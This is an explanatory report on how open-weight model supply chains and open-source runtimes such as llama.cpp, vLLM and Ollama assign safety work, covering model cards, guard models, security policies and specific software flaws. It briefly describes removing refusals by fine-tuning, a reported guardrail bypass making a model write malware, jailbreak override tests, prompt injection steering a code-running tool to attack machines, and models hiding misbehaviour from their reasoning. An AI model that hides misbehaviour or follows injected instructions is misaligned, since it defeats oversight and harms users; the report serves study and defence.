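# How open-source AI projects decide which safety work is theirs

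## The layers between a released model and its user

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, or trained parameters, anyone can download and run. With a hosted service such as ChatGPT, the company keeps the weights on its own servers and can filter requests, close accounts or swap in a corrected model. Publishing the weights ends most of that control. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), released with the two open-weight models it describes, warns that attackers could train the models to stop refusing harmful requests "without the possibility for OpenAI to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access".

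An open-weight model usually passes through several independent projects before it reaches a user. Each project has maintainers, who can accept or refuse changes and who decide its scope, the set of problems they accept as theirs to fix. Engineers call the earlier projects in this chain upstream and the later ones downstream. Nobody runs the whole chain, and a safety measure added upstream reaches the user only if every downstream project keeps it.

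### One model's route to a laptop

OpenAI uploads gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of its two gpt-oss models, to a model hub, a site that hosts models for download. The best-known hub is Hugging Face, which hosts more than 3 million models, according to its prospective owner. Each model has a repository, or folder of files. For example, the file list in *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905*, another account's copy of a Chinese model, includes weights in 62 numbered pieces, configuration files, some Python code, a licence, a README, a deployment guide, and a 52-line chat template, which converts a conversation into the exact text format used to train the model.

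The next step is quantization, which stores each parameter at lower numerical precision so that the model needs less memory. For many releases a third party does this, often a hobbyist with a hub account. OpenAI did most of this work itself for gpt-oss-20b, storing the bulk of the parameters at 4.25 bits each during the later stages of training. The model therefore takes up 12.8 GiB, compared with about 42 GB at the more usual 16 bits, and can run on a machine with 16 GB of memory. Third parties still convert such a model to GGUF, the single-file format that many laptop programs read.

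Other people fine-tune the released model, which means training it further on new data, and upload the result under a new name. Someone else may then quantize that version and upload it again. The file on a user's laptop can therefore be several modifications removed from anything OpenAI tested.

To produce text, the laptop needs an inference runtime, a program that loads the weights and runs them. Georgi Gerganov released the most influential one for home computers, llama.cpp, in March 2023. Willison (2026), in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, quotes its first README: "hacked in an evening - I have no idea if it works correctly". Servers more often use vLLM. Most people see the application built on top of the runtime, such as Ollama, LM Studio or a company's own chatbot.

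| Layer | What happens there | Examples | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model, publishes the weights | OpenAI, Moonshot AI | Companies |
| Hub | Stores and serves the files | Hugging Face, Civitai | Companies |
| Quantization and conversion | Shrinks or reformats the weights | llama.cpp's conversion tools | The runtime's maintainers write the tools; companies and hobbyists run them |
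| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further | Transformers, a software library | Hugging Face, with outside contributors |
| Runtime | Loads the model and produces output | llama.cpp, vLLM, Ollama | Hugging Face staff and volunteers (llama.cpp); a project of the PyTorch Foundation (vLLM); a company (Ollama) |
| Application | Gives the user a window to type in | LM Studio, a firm's own chatbot | Whoever ships the product |

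### Who owns the hub and the runtime

Hugging Face is behind several rows of that table. It runs the hub and maintains Transformers, which Willison credits with supporting the majority of language-model releases. Gerganov and the llama.cpp team joined the company on 20 February 2026. Hugging Face already employed two of the project's core contributors. In its announcement, *GGML and llama.cpp join HF* (2026), it promised that little would change for the project and that the team would "still dedicate 100% of their time maintaining llama.cpp". The two sides also planned "single-click" integration between llama.cpp and Transformers, so that a new model would work in both with little extra effort.

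Then the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face. On 3 September, Huang's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) gave the price as $12,930,300,000. The deal has not closed, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that regulators had yet to clear it. According to the same article, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the recent upheaval in Nvidia's leadership had not derailed the plan.

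Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, promised that the hub would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia hardware to use it. These promises are about competition, and Nvidia's competitors have reason to want them, since AMD, Intel and Qualcomm all backed Hugging Face's latest funding round, according to *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (Deutscher, 2026). Huang says little about safety, listing it with reliability and model evaluation among the things Nvidia's engineering "can help improve". Nvidia also calls itself the largest contributor of open models and data to the hub. If the sale goes through, one company will have a stake in the developer, hub, library and runtime layers. That would not by itself change any project's scope, but it would put Nvidia in a position to ask projects to adopt a common one.

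### Security, model safety and moderation

People in these projects use the word "safety" for three different jobs, and a good deal of confusion comes from mixing them up.

Security protects the user's machine. A repository can contain Python code as well as weights, and a malicious uploader could write code that steals passwords when somebody loads the model. Hubs scan files for such code. In 2025, the file list for Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base model showed the mark "Safe" beside its deployment guide. The mark refers to whether the file carries malware, not to what the model will write.

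Model safety concerns what a model will write, which a malware scanner can't detect. OpenAI tested whether gpt-oss would produce content that its policies forbid, such as advice on committing crimes. On an older set of test questions, the 120b model gave no unsafe answers in the category of non-violent wrongdoing. On a harder set that was closer to real conversations, it stayed within policy 69% of the time in the same category, compared with 66% for o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models.

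Moderators decide what a site may host. If someone trains the refusals out of gpt-oss-20b and uploads the result to a model hub, the hub's staff must decide whether their content rules allow it. The model could pass every malware scan and answer any request without breaking those rules.

### Where a safeguard can sit

Model safety measures come in several physical forms, and the form largely determines what happens to them on the way downstream.

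Some safeguards are built into the model's weights, through refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, or through the choice of training data. OpenAI filtered harmful material out of gpt-oss's early training, especially hazardous knowledge about biology, before teaching the model to refuse. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the Beijing company Moonshot AI removed hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its flagship open-weight model of October 2026. The claim that this made the model worse at hacking is Moonshot's own. Every copy of a model includes the safeguards in its weights, so downstream developers don't have to add them. To preserve these safeguards, developers at the next layer must either leave the weights unchanged or check that the safeguards still work after changing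 them.

Before releasing its model, OpenAI tested how dangerous someone could make it. The company added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded answers to unsafe prompts, then trained the result on biology data from experts and on hacking exercises. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version did not reach "High" capability in either field, a threshold in the company's framework for tracking risks of severe harm. Outside reviewers made 22 recommendations on the method, and OpenAI acted on 11. The argument for release therefore relied on the model's limited capabilities without its refusals, and hardly at all on the refusals lasting.

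Other safeguards depend on the small files that accompany the weights. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a conversation format named harmony, which labels every message with a role and ranks the roles, so that instructions from the system outrank those from the application's developer, which outrank the user's. A company can use this to make its standing instructions, called a system prompt, take priority over anything the user types. The safeguard works only if whoever converts the model copies the chat template, which adds the labels, and the runtime applies it exactly. Even then, it is fairly weak. In a test of user messages written to override the system's instructions, gpt-oss-20b kept to those instructions 64% of the time and gpt-oss-120b 78%, compared with 92% for o4-mini. OpenAI concludes that developers may be less able to use the system message to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts written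 to get around refusals, in gpt-oss than OpenAI is in o4-mini.

The harmony format also separates the model's reasoning and its final answer into different channels. OpenAI deliberately put no training pressure on the reasoning, because models under such pressure can learn to misbehave without revealing it in their reasoning. As a result, the reasoning may contain language that OpenAI's policies would not allow, and a runtime that ignored the channels would show all of it to the user.

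A safeguard can also be a separate program, such as a tool that watermarks generated images or a safety filter that blocks some of what goes into or comes out of a model. The safety checker that shipped with the image generator Stable Diffusion is an early example of a filter. OpenAI offers an open-weight filter for text. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* recommends using it to classify content against a supplied policy, and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* adds that it suits cases where good, explainable labels matter more than speed. To use it, an application's developer has to download a second model, write a policy, accept the delay and decide what to do with each label. If the developer skips this work, the main model runs just as well and the user sees no error message.

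The last layer is documents. A model card describes a model's uses, limits and tests, and a licence or usage policy sets conditions on the people who use it. These safeguards survive if everyone who re-uploads the model copies the text and everyone who downloads it reads and follows it. People who re-upload models often do copy the text. The duplicate of Kimi K2 kept its licence and README, and a third-party upload of the later Kimi K3 repeats the original model card. It is much harder to tell from a file list whether anyone complies.

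### What developers ask of deployers

In its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI explicitly passes safety work on to developers and enterprises, who "will need to implement extra safeguards in order to replicate the system-level protections" of OpenAI's own products. OpenAI publishes "system cards" for its hosted products, but it calls this document a "model card" because other people will build the systems around gpt-oss and make "their own decisions about how to keep those systems safe".

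Some of the work is specific. Developers should not show users the model's reasoning "without further filtering, moderation, or summarization". They can build monitors that read the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, as OpenAI hopes they will, and fine-tune the model against jailbreaks they encounter. The general sentence about replicating protections is vaguer, since it applies only "in some contexts" and does not list the protections. It is also written for deployers with engineers. Someone who runs gpt-oss-20b at home through a desktop program is neither a developer nor an enterprise, and the program's maker may see itself as a tool supplier with no deployment of its own to look after.

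Kimi K3.1 Pro is a useful comparison because few people could run it at home. Moonshot's launch post, the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, promised the full weights by 4 November 2026, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their arrival on Hugging Face the next day. The model's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, so its deployers will mostly be organisations with servers, the sort of reader OpenAI had in mind.

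The hub page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* offers deployers ready-made commands. The one for the Transformers library has them grant a security permission, `trust_remote_code=True`, which lets Python code from the repository run on their machine. The vLLM recipe has three steps, none of which adds a filter: install the program, start the server, and send it a request. This is weak evidence about Moonshot's attitude, since Hugging Face supplies similar recipes for many models, but a hurried engineer will paste the recipe as written.

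Kimi's deployers also get safety advice from NVIDIA, which did not train the model. In its own card for Kimi K3, the model from which Moonshot made K3.1 Pro, NVIDIA tells them that "iterative testing and validation at both unit and system levels are essential" before deployment. It does not name a filter or set a pass mark. NVIDIA also lists the training data as undisclosed and notes that Moonshot's original card does not identify the datasets, so deployers have to test the model without knowing what it was trained on.

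## How maintainers answer requests for safety features

In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI leaves deployers to build their own filters. Deployers who don't want to build a filter can ask the maintainers of a runtime or library to include one. They file the request in the project's issue tracker, a public list of bug reports and feature requests that most open-source projects keep on the code-hosting site GitHub.

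### From request to decision

Anyone with a GitHub account can request a feature in llama.cpp through a form, which labels the request "enhancement" and requires people to confirm that they are running the latest code. A note at the top directs new ideas to a separate discussion area unless they already have support, because the maintainers want to keep the issue tracker for enhancements "that the community has agreed needs to be implemented". This rule probably puts requests for moderation at a disadvantage, because people disagree more about moderation than about faster code.

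Maintainers use labels to sort incoming issues. In June 2024, llama.cpp had one label for low-severity bugs, such as cosmetic flaws, and another for features that malfunction but remain usable. These labels are based on how badly the program malfunctions. A runtime that prints clear instructions for a crime is not malfunctioning, so a complaint about it has no obvious severity label.

If the maintainers like an idea, someone still has to write the code and submit it as a pull request, a proposed change to the project. A maintainer then reviews the change and either merges or rejects it.

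Issue trackers often don't make clear why a request failed. Whoever closes an issue on GitHub can choose a reason, such as "completed", "not planned" or "duplicate", but maintainers can use "not planned" both for ideas they oppose and for ideas they like but have no time for. Some projects also run a bot that closes inactive issues, so a request can be closed without anyone having decided against it. Counting closed safety requests would therefore overstate how many the maintainers had considered and rejected.

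The people who can merge changes decide, and it may take only two of them. Users can argue in the comments but have no vote. In *security*, the llama.cpp contributor ngxson (2026) proposed narrowing what the project counts as a vulnerability, and ServeurpersoCom approved and merged the change on 11 January 2026. ngxson had also asked Georgi Gerganov, the project's founder, to review it.

Contribution rules have tightened since AI made reports and code easy to produce. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026), a study of how open-source projects govern AI-written contributions, found that maintainers complain most consistently about a bottleneck in code review. One remedy is to require contributors to get approval in an issue before they submit a significant change. Otherwise, maintainers have to decide whether they want the change after the code has been written. According to *An Empirical Study of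 Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), GitHub now lets maintainers limit how many pull requests a user may have open, or turn pull requests off.

Reports written without much human involvement tend to get less attention. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) found that maintainers replied less to reports of bugs that AI had discovered. Of 160 such reports closed within 90 days, 96 had no clear verdict. One possible explanation is that no person was there to answer follow-up questions. These were bug reports, and a feature request that no person takes responsibility for may well do worse.

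### Whose job developers think it is

Issue trackers record outcomes better than reasons, so the best evidence on how developers think comes from interviews. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems. Seven were open-source contributors from six projects, and others worked at companies or universities. The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always thought someone elsewhere in the supply chain should deal with it.

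An academic who had developed a general method for tuning models could think of no misuse specific to it. Another interviewee compared his work to making the machines that make pipes, which a customer might use for gun barrels, and said, "I didn't make the gun." An engineer who built translation demos from open-source parts didn't take full responsibility for the framework he had used. He expected the next engineer to know about bias, and placed final responsibility with the client who deployed the service. A technical lead at a virtual-reality company with defence customers worked closer to users, but he was glad that programme managers stood between his engineers and the people using the software.

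Widder and Nafus trace much of this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that the author of one needn't know the details of the others. Modularity is good engineering, and it lets the developers of llama.cpp support hundreds of models they did not train. But Widder and Nafus argue that programmers carry the habit over from code to people, until they treat the person harmed by a system as another detail outside the module. Their interviews took place before llama.cpp existed, and can't show how common this is because the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts.

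A companion study addresses filters more directly. For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed eleven developers, moderators and users of one open-source program for making deepfakes, videos that replace one person's face with another's. They chose the project because its leaders had publicly opposed non-consensual pornography and other abuses. That opposition suggested its maintainers were more likely than most to build in a safeguard.

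The project's leaders discussed a filter to stop the program from producing pornography and a watermark to identify its videos as fake, but decided against both. Anyone can change open-source code, so someone could "just rip it out again", as one leader put it. Another feared that users would move to a fork, a separately developed copy of the project, where nobody enforced ethical rules.

Several participants also thought their licence limited what they could do. The project uses the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone run the software for any purpose, a principle that free-software advocates call Freedom 0. One leader, who had helped choose the licence, lamented that the project could not control what people did with the program. The licence does stop the project from forbidding a use, but the project can still ship a filter, as long as others are free to remove it.

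The leaders did control whom they helped. They banned people who asked for advice on making pornographic deepfakes and told them, in one leader's words, "we refuse to support you". But the same leader conceded that people making such videos wouldn't mention it. A leader who sometimes learned of pornographic uses from crash logs said he tried to overlook such uses because the logs helped him improve the software.

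Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) studied the downstream developers who are supposed to pick up this work. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, they interviewed 16 developers who build software on existing models, surveyed 86 more, and compared their concerns with 874 reported AI incidents. The developers generally knew what could go wrong, but their precautions were unsystematic and often inadequate when they chose a model. Their main difficulty was a lack of concrete guidance. The translation engineer's assumption about the next person in the chain was therefore half right, since that person probably knows about the problem but may do little about it.

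Balayn and Yurrita (2025), who interviewed 71 practitioners about supply chains for language models, say that people who don't know how the chain works may trust other parts of it too much. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly pass the blame along.

*Ethics by Configuration* (2026) examined 40,079 files of instructions for AI coding agents, from 8,893 GitHub repositories. Ethics-related statements appeared in 61.5% of the repositories. In 702 samples that were read closely, the rules mostly concerned people involved in developing the software, with much less about its users or society. Accountability rules usually required the agent to stop and ask a human for approval. Fairness rules mainly covered accessibility and translation, and none of the samples mentioned discrimination.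 This narrow focus is partly to be expected because the files are meant to direct development work, so it doesn't show that the developers never think about users.

### Requests for guard models and moderation

A guard model is trained to label text as safe or unsafe, so that another program can block what it flags. A handful of public records show how maintainers handle guard models. These records came from searching projects' trackers, release notes and documentation for mentions of guard models and moderation. They are not a representative sample, and they are weak evidence of how often maintainers refuse requests.

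On 27 May 2024 a user of Ollama opened issue 4662, "Can Ollama be ran with Nemo Guardrails". NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's toolkit for placing checks around a chatbot. The issue was labelled "bug", although Ollama has a separate label for feature requests. The list of issues shows no reply. The user asked only whether Ollama would work alongside someone else's filter, and did not suggest in the title that Ollama should moderate anything itself.

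On 30 March 2026, a user of huntr, a site that pays for reports of security flaws, reported a way to bypass the safety guardrails of Llama-3.1-8b-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and make it write malware. The user filed the report against vLLM, the program running the model. Its status is "not applicable", with no reason given. That label alone doesn't show that refusals were judged to be the model developer's responsibility, because more than a dozen other vLLM reports on the same list have it too, including several that allege a straightforward break-in.

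Maintainers have accepted some requests. Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications on its models, gained a moderation endpoint, an address where applications can send text to be checked for harmful content. Llama Stack is closer to the application than vLLM or llama.cpp is, and it already had "safety shields", so the endpoint fitted work that its maintainers considered theirs.

Runtimes and libraries also readily support guard models, treating them like any other model. Hugging Face's *huggingface/transformers v4.51.3-LlamaGuard-preview* added Llama Guard 4, which checks both text and images, to the Transformers library. Ollama's *Llama Guard 3* page offers an earlier version in two sizes, each of which starts with a single command. vLLM's *Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B* guide explains how to run a similar model from Qwen, Alibaba's AI team. In each case, the user still has to connect the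 guard to the main model and decide what to do when it flags content.

This suggests that the form of a request matters a good deal. Supporting a guard model is the kind of work a runtime's maintainers do every week. If they are asked to make the runtime check every answer with that model, they have to take a position on what other people's models should write.

### The wrong layer

The most technical reason for declining such a request is that the filter belongs in a different program. This is a good argument where servers are concerned. Red Hat Research Quarterly describes an open-source service that sits between users and a model running on vLLM and sends text through the detectors the operator has chosen. NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard Integration* guide gives an example where vLLM runs the guard model and NeMo Guardrails controls when it is called. NVIDIA reports significantly better moderation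 from this than from its self-check method. Neither setup needs a filter inside vLLM, and keeping it outside also lets a hospital and a games company use the same runtime with different rules.

The argument that another program should handle safety is much weaker on a laptop, where there may be no other program. The llama.cpp maintainers advise users in *SECURITY.md* to run tools that detect prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads. A company can assign someone to do this, but a person who has downloaded a chat program may never see the advice, and it is unclear who else would act on it.

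*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced models with known vulnerabilities from Hugging Face into code on GitHub and found a similar gap in security work, between the warnings issued about models and the way developers build them into applications. Maintainers can reasonably say that a safeguard belongs at the next layer when somebody there has agreed to provide it, but otherwise they are only describing where it is missing.

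### Neutral tools

Another reason maintainers give is that a general tool is neutral and its users are responsible for what they do with it. Participants in the deepfake study compared their program to paint and to Photoshop. *Responsible AI Practices*, a research review by Ruster, lists perceived neutrality as one of four common barriers to responsible practice, along with modularity, lack of power to act and organisational culture.

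The argument that makers of general-purpose tools aren't responsible for how people use them has some merit for a program like llama.cpp, which does much the same arithmetic whether the model is writing a recipe or a threat. Its maintainers can't foresee most uses, and restricting them would mean making moral judgments on behalf of people in many countries. But developers make the same argument about far less general tools, such as face-swapping software. Widder and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate that 96% of deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography. Since developers use the argument for both kinds of program, it doesn't establish how general a tool has to be before its makers are no longer responsible for its uses.

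Design also affects who can use a program and what they can do with it, even when the designer has no particular use in mind. One participant in the deepfake study suspected that the developers had deliberately kept the program hard to use, to deter people with bad intentions. Meanwhile, the program's leaders were trying to make it more accessible and its results more realistic.

### Too few people

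Maintainers' time is scarce. An engineer told Widder and Nafus that he had no time set aside in a normal week for responsible AI, and that nobody above him had asked for it. Open-source maintainers also have to sort through AI-written submissions. *Copilot or Culprit?* reports that they rejected 23.53% of the AI-generated examples meant to reproduce a bug, compared with 5.14% of the others.

AI can also write the filter, which helps the contributor more than the maintainer. The Llama Stack change shows that a basic moderation interface can be fairly small, but someone then has to decide which categories to block, respond to complaints about mistakes and replace the guard model when a better one comes out. For instance, Llama Guard 3 covers eight languages, so a project with users worldwide would soon get complaints from people who speak other languages.

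Separate safety projects could take on some of this, though they appear to attract far less activity. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) collected all 989 issues from 13 libraries for measuring or reducing bias, two of which had none. By comparison, the copy of Ollama's tracker on Hugging Face has entries numbered up to about 8,690, including pull requests. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and AI safety, calls for more open safety tools and notes that the different specialists who might build them still don't share a vocabulary.

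Of the reasons maintainers give for declining safety features, a lack of people is the easiest to change, since funding can pay for their time. It is also the least convincing when a company employs a project's core team, as Hugging Face now does for llama.cpp. The llama.cpp maintainers may still have better things to do, but choosing that work over a safety feature is a decision about priorities.

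### Removable filters and false refusals

Anyone can delete a safeguard from open-source code, so how much misuse it prevents depends on who would bother to delete it. One participant in the deepfake study said that people who want to make abusive pornography often have little interest in how the software works and "just want the end result". He thought restrictions would stop many of them, though a very good programmer could remove the restrictions. Widder and colleagues agree that a tool's design makes some uses less likely because getting around it takes time and skill.

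A filter may still prevent some misuse even if a fork can remove it, because someone has to maintain the fork and users have to find it and trust it. But one popular fork can give an unfiltered version to people who couldn't remove the filter themselves. Neither side in the deepfake project had tested its argument, because the leaders never shipped the filter.

The broader argument for a removable safeguard is that most users keep the default settings. This is plausible, but none of the interview studies measured how many users of a runtime do so. If most do, a filter switched on by default would reach most of the people who might casually misuse a model, but also most of those with legitimate work to do.

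Which effect is larger depends on how rare harmful requests are. If 50 of 10,000 requests are harmful, a filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest will stop 45 harmful requests and 199 legitimate ones. These figures are invented, but the problem is general. To stop only as many legitimate requests as harmful ones, the filter could wrongly block no more than about 0.45% of legitimate requests. Even at 2%, the filter may be worth having if preventing one harmful answer matters more than inconveniencing four or five people, which is easier to argue for instructions on making a weapon than for swearing.

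Legitimate users can switch the filter off, which limits how much it hinders them. A nurse asking about overdoses or a researcher studying malware would soon learn how. If they are the main people who switch it off, the default works fairly well, because it still covers casual misuse. But someone whose program fails on one request in fifty may not know that a filter caused the failure, and will report a bug to the runtime's maintainers. The maintainers would deal with much of the trouble caused by false refusals and get little of the filter's benefit, which is a good reason to expect them to reject it even if it would do more good than harm.

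Guard models also take up memory, which is limited on small machines. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and needs a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, more than gpt-oss-20b itself needs. The smaller version of Llama Guard 3 has about one billion parameters, which would take up roughly half a gigabyte at four bits per parameter. Memory use is therefore a weak objection to guard models in general, though a fair one to the larger models.

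The leaders of the deepfake project accepted one kind of overblocking. One of them had no objection to consensual pornography, but he supported a ban on helping people make any pornography because he wasn't willing to spend time working out who had consented. The leaders were also under outside pressure to act. Google had dropped the project from its search results, and GitHub had put its page behind a login. To get the login requirement lifted, a leader removed pornographic images from old issue threads and adopted a code of conduct. The project's licence didn't change, and anyone could still delete a filter.

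## What inference runtimes accept as a security flaw

A runtime's maintainers can turn down a request for a filter, but they can't easily ignore a report that attackers can use their program to break into a computer. Most projects explain how they handle such reports in a security policy, usually in a file named SECURITY.md. If a report fits the policy, the maintainers discuss it privately and try to release a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. If it doesn't, they treat it as an ordinary bug or close it. For most runtimes, the policy is therefore the closest thing to a written statement of scope.

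### How llama.cpp narrowed its policy

Until January 2026, llama.cpp's *Security Policy* asked people to privately report vulnerabilities in any part of the code. The maintainers made a large exception for the topics covered in their advice on running the program safely, which they said did not count as vulnerabilities. They told users to run untrusted models in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a virtual machine, and to keep the bundled web server, llama-server, away from untrusted networks.

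The change ngxson proposed that month kept this exception and added a list of covered code. As of March 2026, llama.cpp's *Security Policy* covers the core library, the ggml library that does the arithmetic, the Python package for GGUF files, and the server. For the server, it excludes the web interface, experimental features, features not recommended for untrusted environments, and denial of service (bugs that let an attacker crash or stall the program). People who find problems elsewhere should open a public issue, or write to the original developers if the flaw is in third-party code that llama.cpp bundles.

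People who report a flaw must now include a working proof of concept, meaning a script or file that triggers it. The old policy allowed AI-generated reports if the sender disclosed how they had used AI and checked the result by hand. The new policy allows AI only to assist, and the maintainers reject reports written entirely by AI.

Some of the exclusions follow from how the maintainers expect people to use the program. One excluded feature connects models to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). On the day the policy changed, ngxson described a planned part of this feature as "intended to be used only on private deployment". If someone puts such a feature on the internet and a stranger abuses it, the maintainers can fairly say they never offered it for that purpose. Excluding crashes makes sense on a laptop, where the user can restart the program, but less sense on a server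 that an office shares.

The list of covered code partly conflicts with the older exception, which says that topics in the maintainers' advice to users aren't vulnerabilities. The server is on the list, but the maintainers advise users not to expose it to untrusted networks. Read strictly, the exception would rule out an attack by a stranger over the internet and leave only attacks from inside a trusted network. The code that reads model files is also on the list, but running an untrusted model outside a sandbox is considered the user's mistake. In both cases, the maintainers can accept or reject a report without contradicting their policy.

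### How vLLM and Ollama compare

vLLM's *Security Policy*, in a copy from June 2026, ranks flaws by severity and doesn't list directories. Ollama's security policy, as of release 0.9.0, is about a page long and does neither.

| | llama.cpp | vLLM | Ollama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to send a report | Private form on GitHub | Private form on GitHub | An email address, hello@ollama.com |
| What it covers | Four listed parts of the code | The whole project, subject to a separate threat model | No limits stated |
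| Denial of service | Excluded for the server | Moderate severity | Not mentioned |
| What a report must contain | Working proof of concept | No stated minimum | Description, steps to reproduce, likely impact, possible fixes |
| Reports written by AI | Rejected if AI wrote all of it | No rule | No rule |

A vulnerability management team sorts the reports that vLLM receives. vLLM's *Vulnerability Management* page names four members, up from two in an earlier version. The team develops fixes for critical and high-severity flaws in private, since these could let an attacker run code or steal a lot of data. It fixes lesser flaws in public so that more people can review the fix and adopt it sooner.

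vLLM also warns some organisations before it announces a serious flaw. Sidhpurwala (2025), in *Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project*, a message from a team member at Red Hat, opened this scheme only to distributors of open-source operating systems. The policy now also admits companies that ship or use vLLM if they meet one of three conditions, such as running it on a large scale. Hobbyists and small firms learn of the flaw along with everyone else.

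In the threat model in their security guide, vLLM's maintainers assume that deployments run on a trusted network. Machines that run a model together exchange unencrypted messages and accept connections from anywhere, so the operator has to isolate them. The operator can set an API key, but it protects only some of the server's addresses. Without the key, anyone who can reach the server can still run the model through `/invocations` and, in some configurations, replace the model's weights through another address. The maintainers document these gaps and tell operators to block the unprotected addresses with a gateway in front of the server.

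vLLM's scope is therefore less generous than its severity table suggests. Its maintainers, like those of llama.cpp, leave a good deal of protection to whoever runs the program, but they express it as conditions for safe use instead of a list of exclusions.

The two projects differ more over crashes. By default, vLLM limits the size of images, audio files and requests, which its maintainers say is to stop attackers from exhausting a server's memory. Sen, Longoria and Liu's *LIMA* attributes 12 of 60 published flaws in four runtimes to exhausted resources, with 11 of the 12 in vLLM and none in llama.cpp. The same researchers crashed llama-server with a grammar file containing 50,000 nested brackets, and again with a deeply nested data format, so the count doesn't mean llama.cpp is harder to crash. llama.cpp's exclusion is too recent to explain that count, but it will make future comparisons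 between the projects unreliable, because vLLM records as a security flaw what llama.cpp may record as a bug.

### Harmful output

None of the three security policies treats harmful text from a model as a vulnerability. llama.cpp's policy covers parts of the code, and vLLM bases its severity levels on whether an attacker can run code, take data or interrupt the service. Ollama's policy doesn't define a vulnerability, so it leaves open whether harmful output counts as one.

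Runtime projects have good reason not to treat harmful model output as a security flaw. A vulnerability report is supposed to end in a patch, and a runtime's maintainers can't patch a model's weights. If a model writes malware when it runs on vLLM, it will do much the same on llama.cpp. Keeping the problem secret for 90 days, as llama.cpp asks reporters to do, would achieve little if nobody in the project could use the time to fix it. Security teams would also have to judge what models ought to write, which is a different skill from finding memory errors. Sen and colleagues also separate a model's behavior from the runtime's security, pointing out that a model can behave well and still come in a file built to attack the program that loads it.

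The argument is weaker when the runtime causes the harmful output. If a runtime applies gpt-oss's chat template incorrectly, for example, or shows users the model's unfiltered reasoning, the fault is in the runtime's code and its maintainers can fix it. None of the policies has a category for such a fault, so it would probably be treated as an ordinary bug, with no severity rating and no warning to users.

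llama.cpp's template parser isn't in one of the covered directories anyway. Debian's *CVE-2026-18581* page describes a flaw that lets someone with local access crash the parser with a few characters. Someone reported it in a public issue, as the policy asks, and the record says that the project had not yet responded. By then the method of attack was public too.

Harmful output can also become a security problem when a program acts on it. vLLM has a demonstration tool that runs code written by the model inside a container, a partly isolated environment. By default the container can reach the network, so hidden instructions in a web page could lead the model to write code that attacks other machines. vLLM's maintainers warn about this and suggest that operators build a stricter sandbox. The tool is off unless an operator turns it on, so the warning is a more reasonable substitute for a fix.

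### Cyera's ten flaws in llama.cpp

In *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, Tokarev and Itach (2026) of the security company Cyera reported ten flaws in llama.cpp, mostly memory-management errors. When they checked again on 1 June 2026, five were still unpatched. They identify four of those five, all in code that llama.cpp's security policy covers.

Two of the flaws are in the core library. In one, the program multiplies numbers without checking whether the result is too large, so it can reserve too little memory. In the other, it can write past the end of its memory while restoring a saved session. The policy clearly covers the first. It also covers the second, unless the maintainers regard a saved session from a stranger as an untrusted input, a topic their safety advice covers.

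The other two are in llama-server and share a cause. An operator can set the server to unload a model after a period without requests. The server may then free the model's memory while it is still processing a request that has just arrived, and go on to read that memory after it holds something else. An attacker who has filled the memory with their own data can influence what the program does next. Tokarev and Itach managed this about once in 100 attempts. They stopped before running their own code on the server, which would have taken at least two more steps. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631 llama.cpp* (2026) nevertheless calls one of these flaws "remote code execution". In August, Red Hat rated it high severity and listed no fixed version.

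The maintainers could give two reasons for excluding the server flaws, but neither is very convincing. They could call the flaws denial of service, since most attempts only crash the program, but an attacker who controls what the program reads from memory has gone further than a crash. They could also point out that they tell people not to expose the server to untrusted networks, but the attack also works from inside an office network that the operator trusted. The flaws only affect servers where the operator has turned on the unloading feature, so fewer servers are affected than the severity scores suggest.

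The new policy doesn't fully explain the maintainers' decisions. Cyera reported the multiplication flaw on 13 July 2025, and the maintainers closed the report without a fix on 5 January 2026, six days before they narrowed the policy, which until then had covered the whole project. They closed the report on the server flaws around May, about a month after receiving it. Cyera's timeline gives no reason for either decision, and the reports were private, so only one side of the dispute is public.

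Another flaw, in a sample Android app, fell outside llama.cpp's list of directories. The list leaves out sample apps, perhaps because nobody is supposed to rely on them, but Tokarev and Itach found that dozens of projects had copied this one. The maintainers had already replaced the faulty code by the time Cyera reported it on 7 January, and they closed the report the same day. The replacement protects only some uses, according to Cyera, and developers who copied the old version keep the original flaw until they update their apps.

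### Ollama's memory leak

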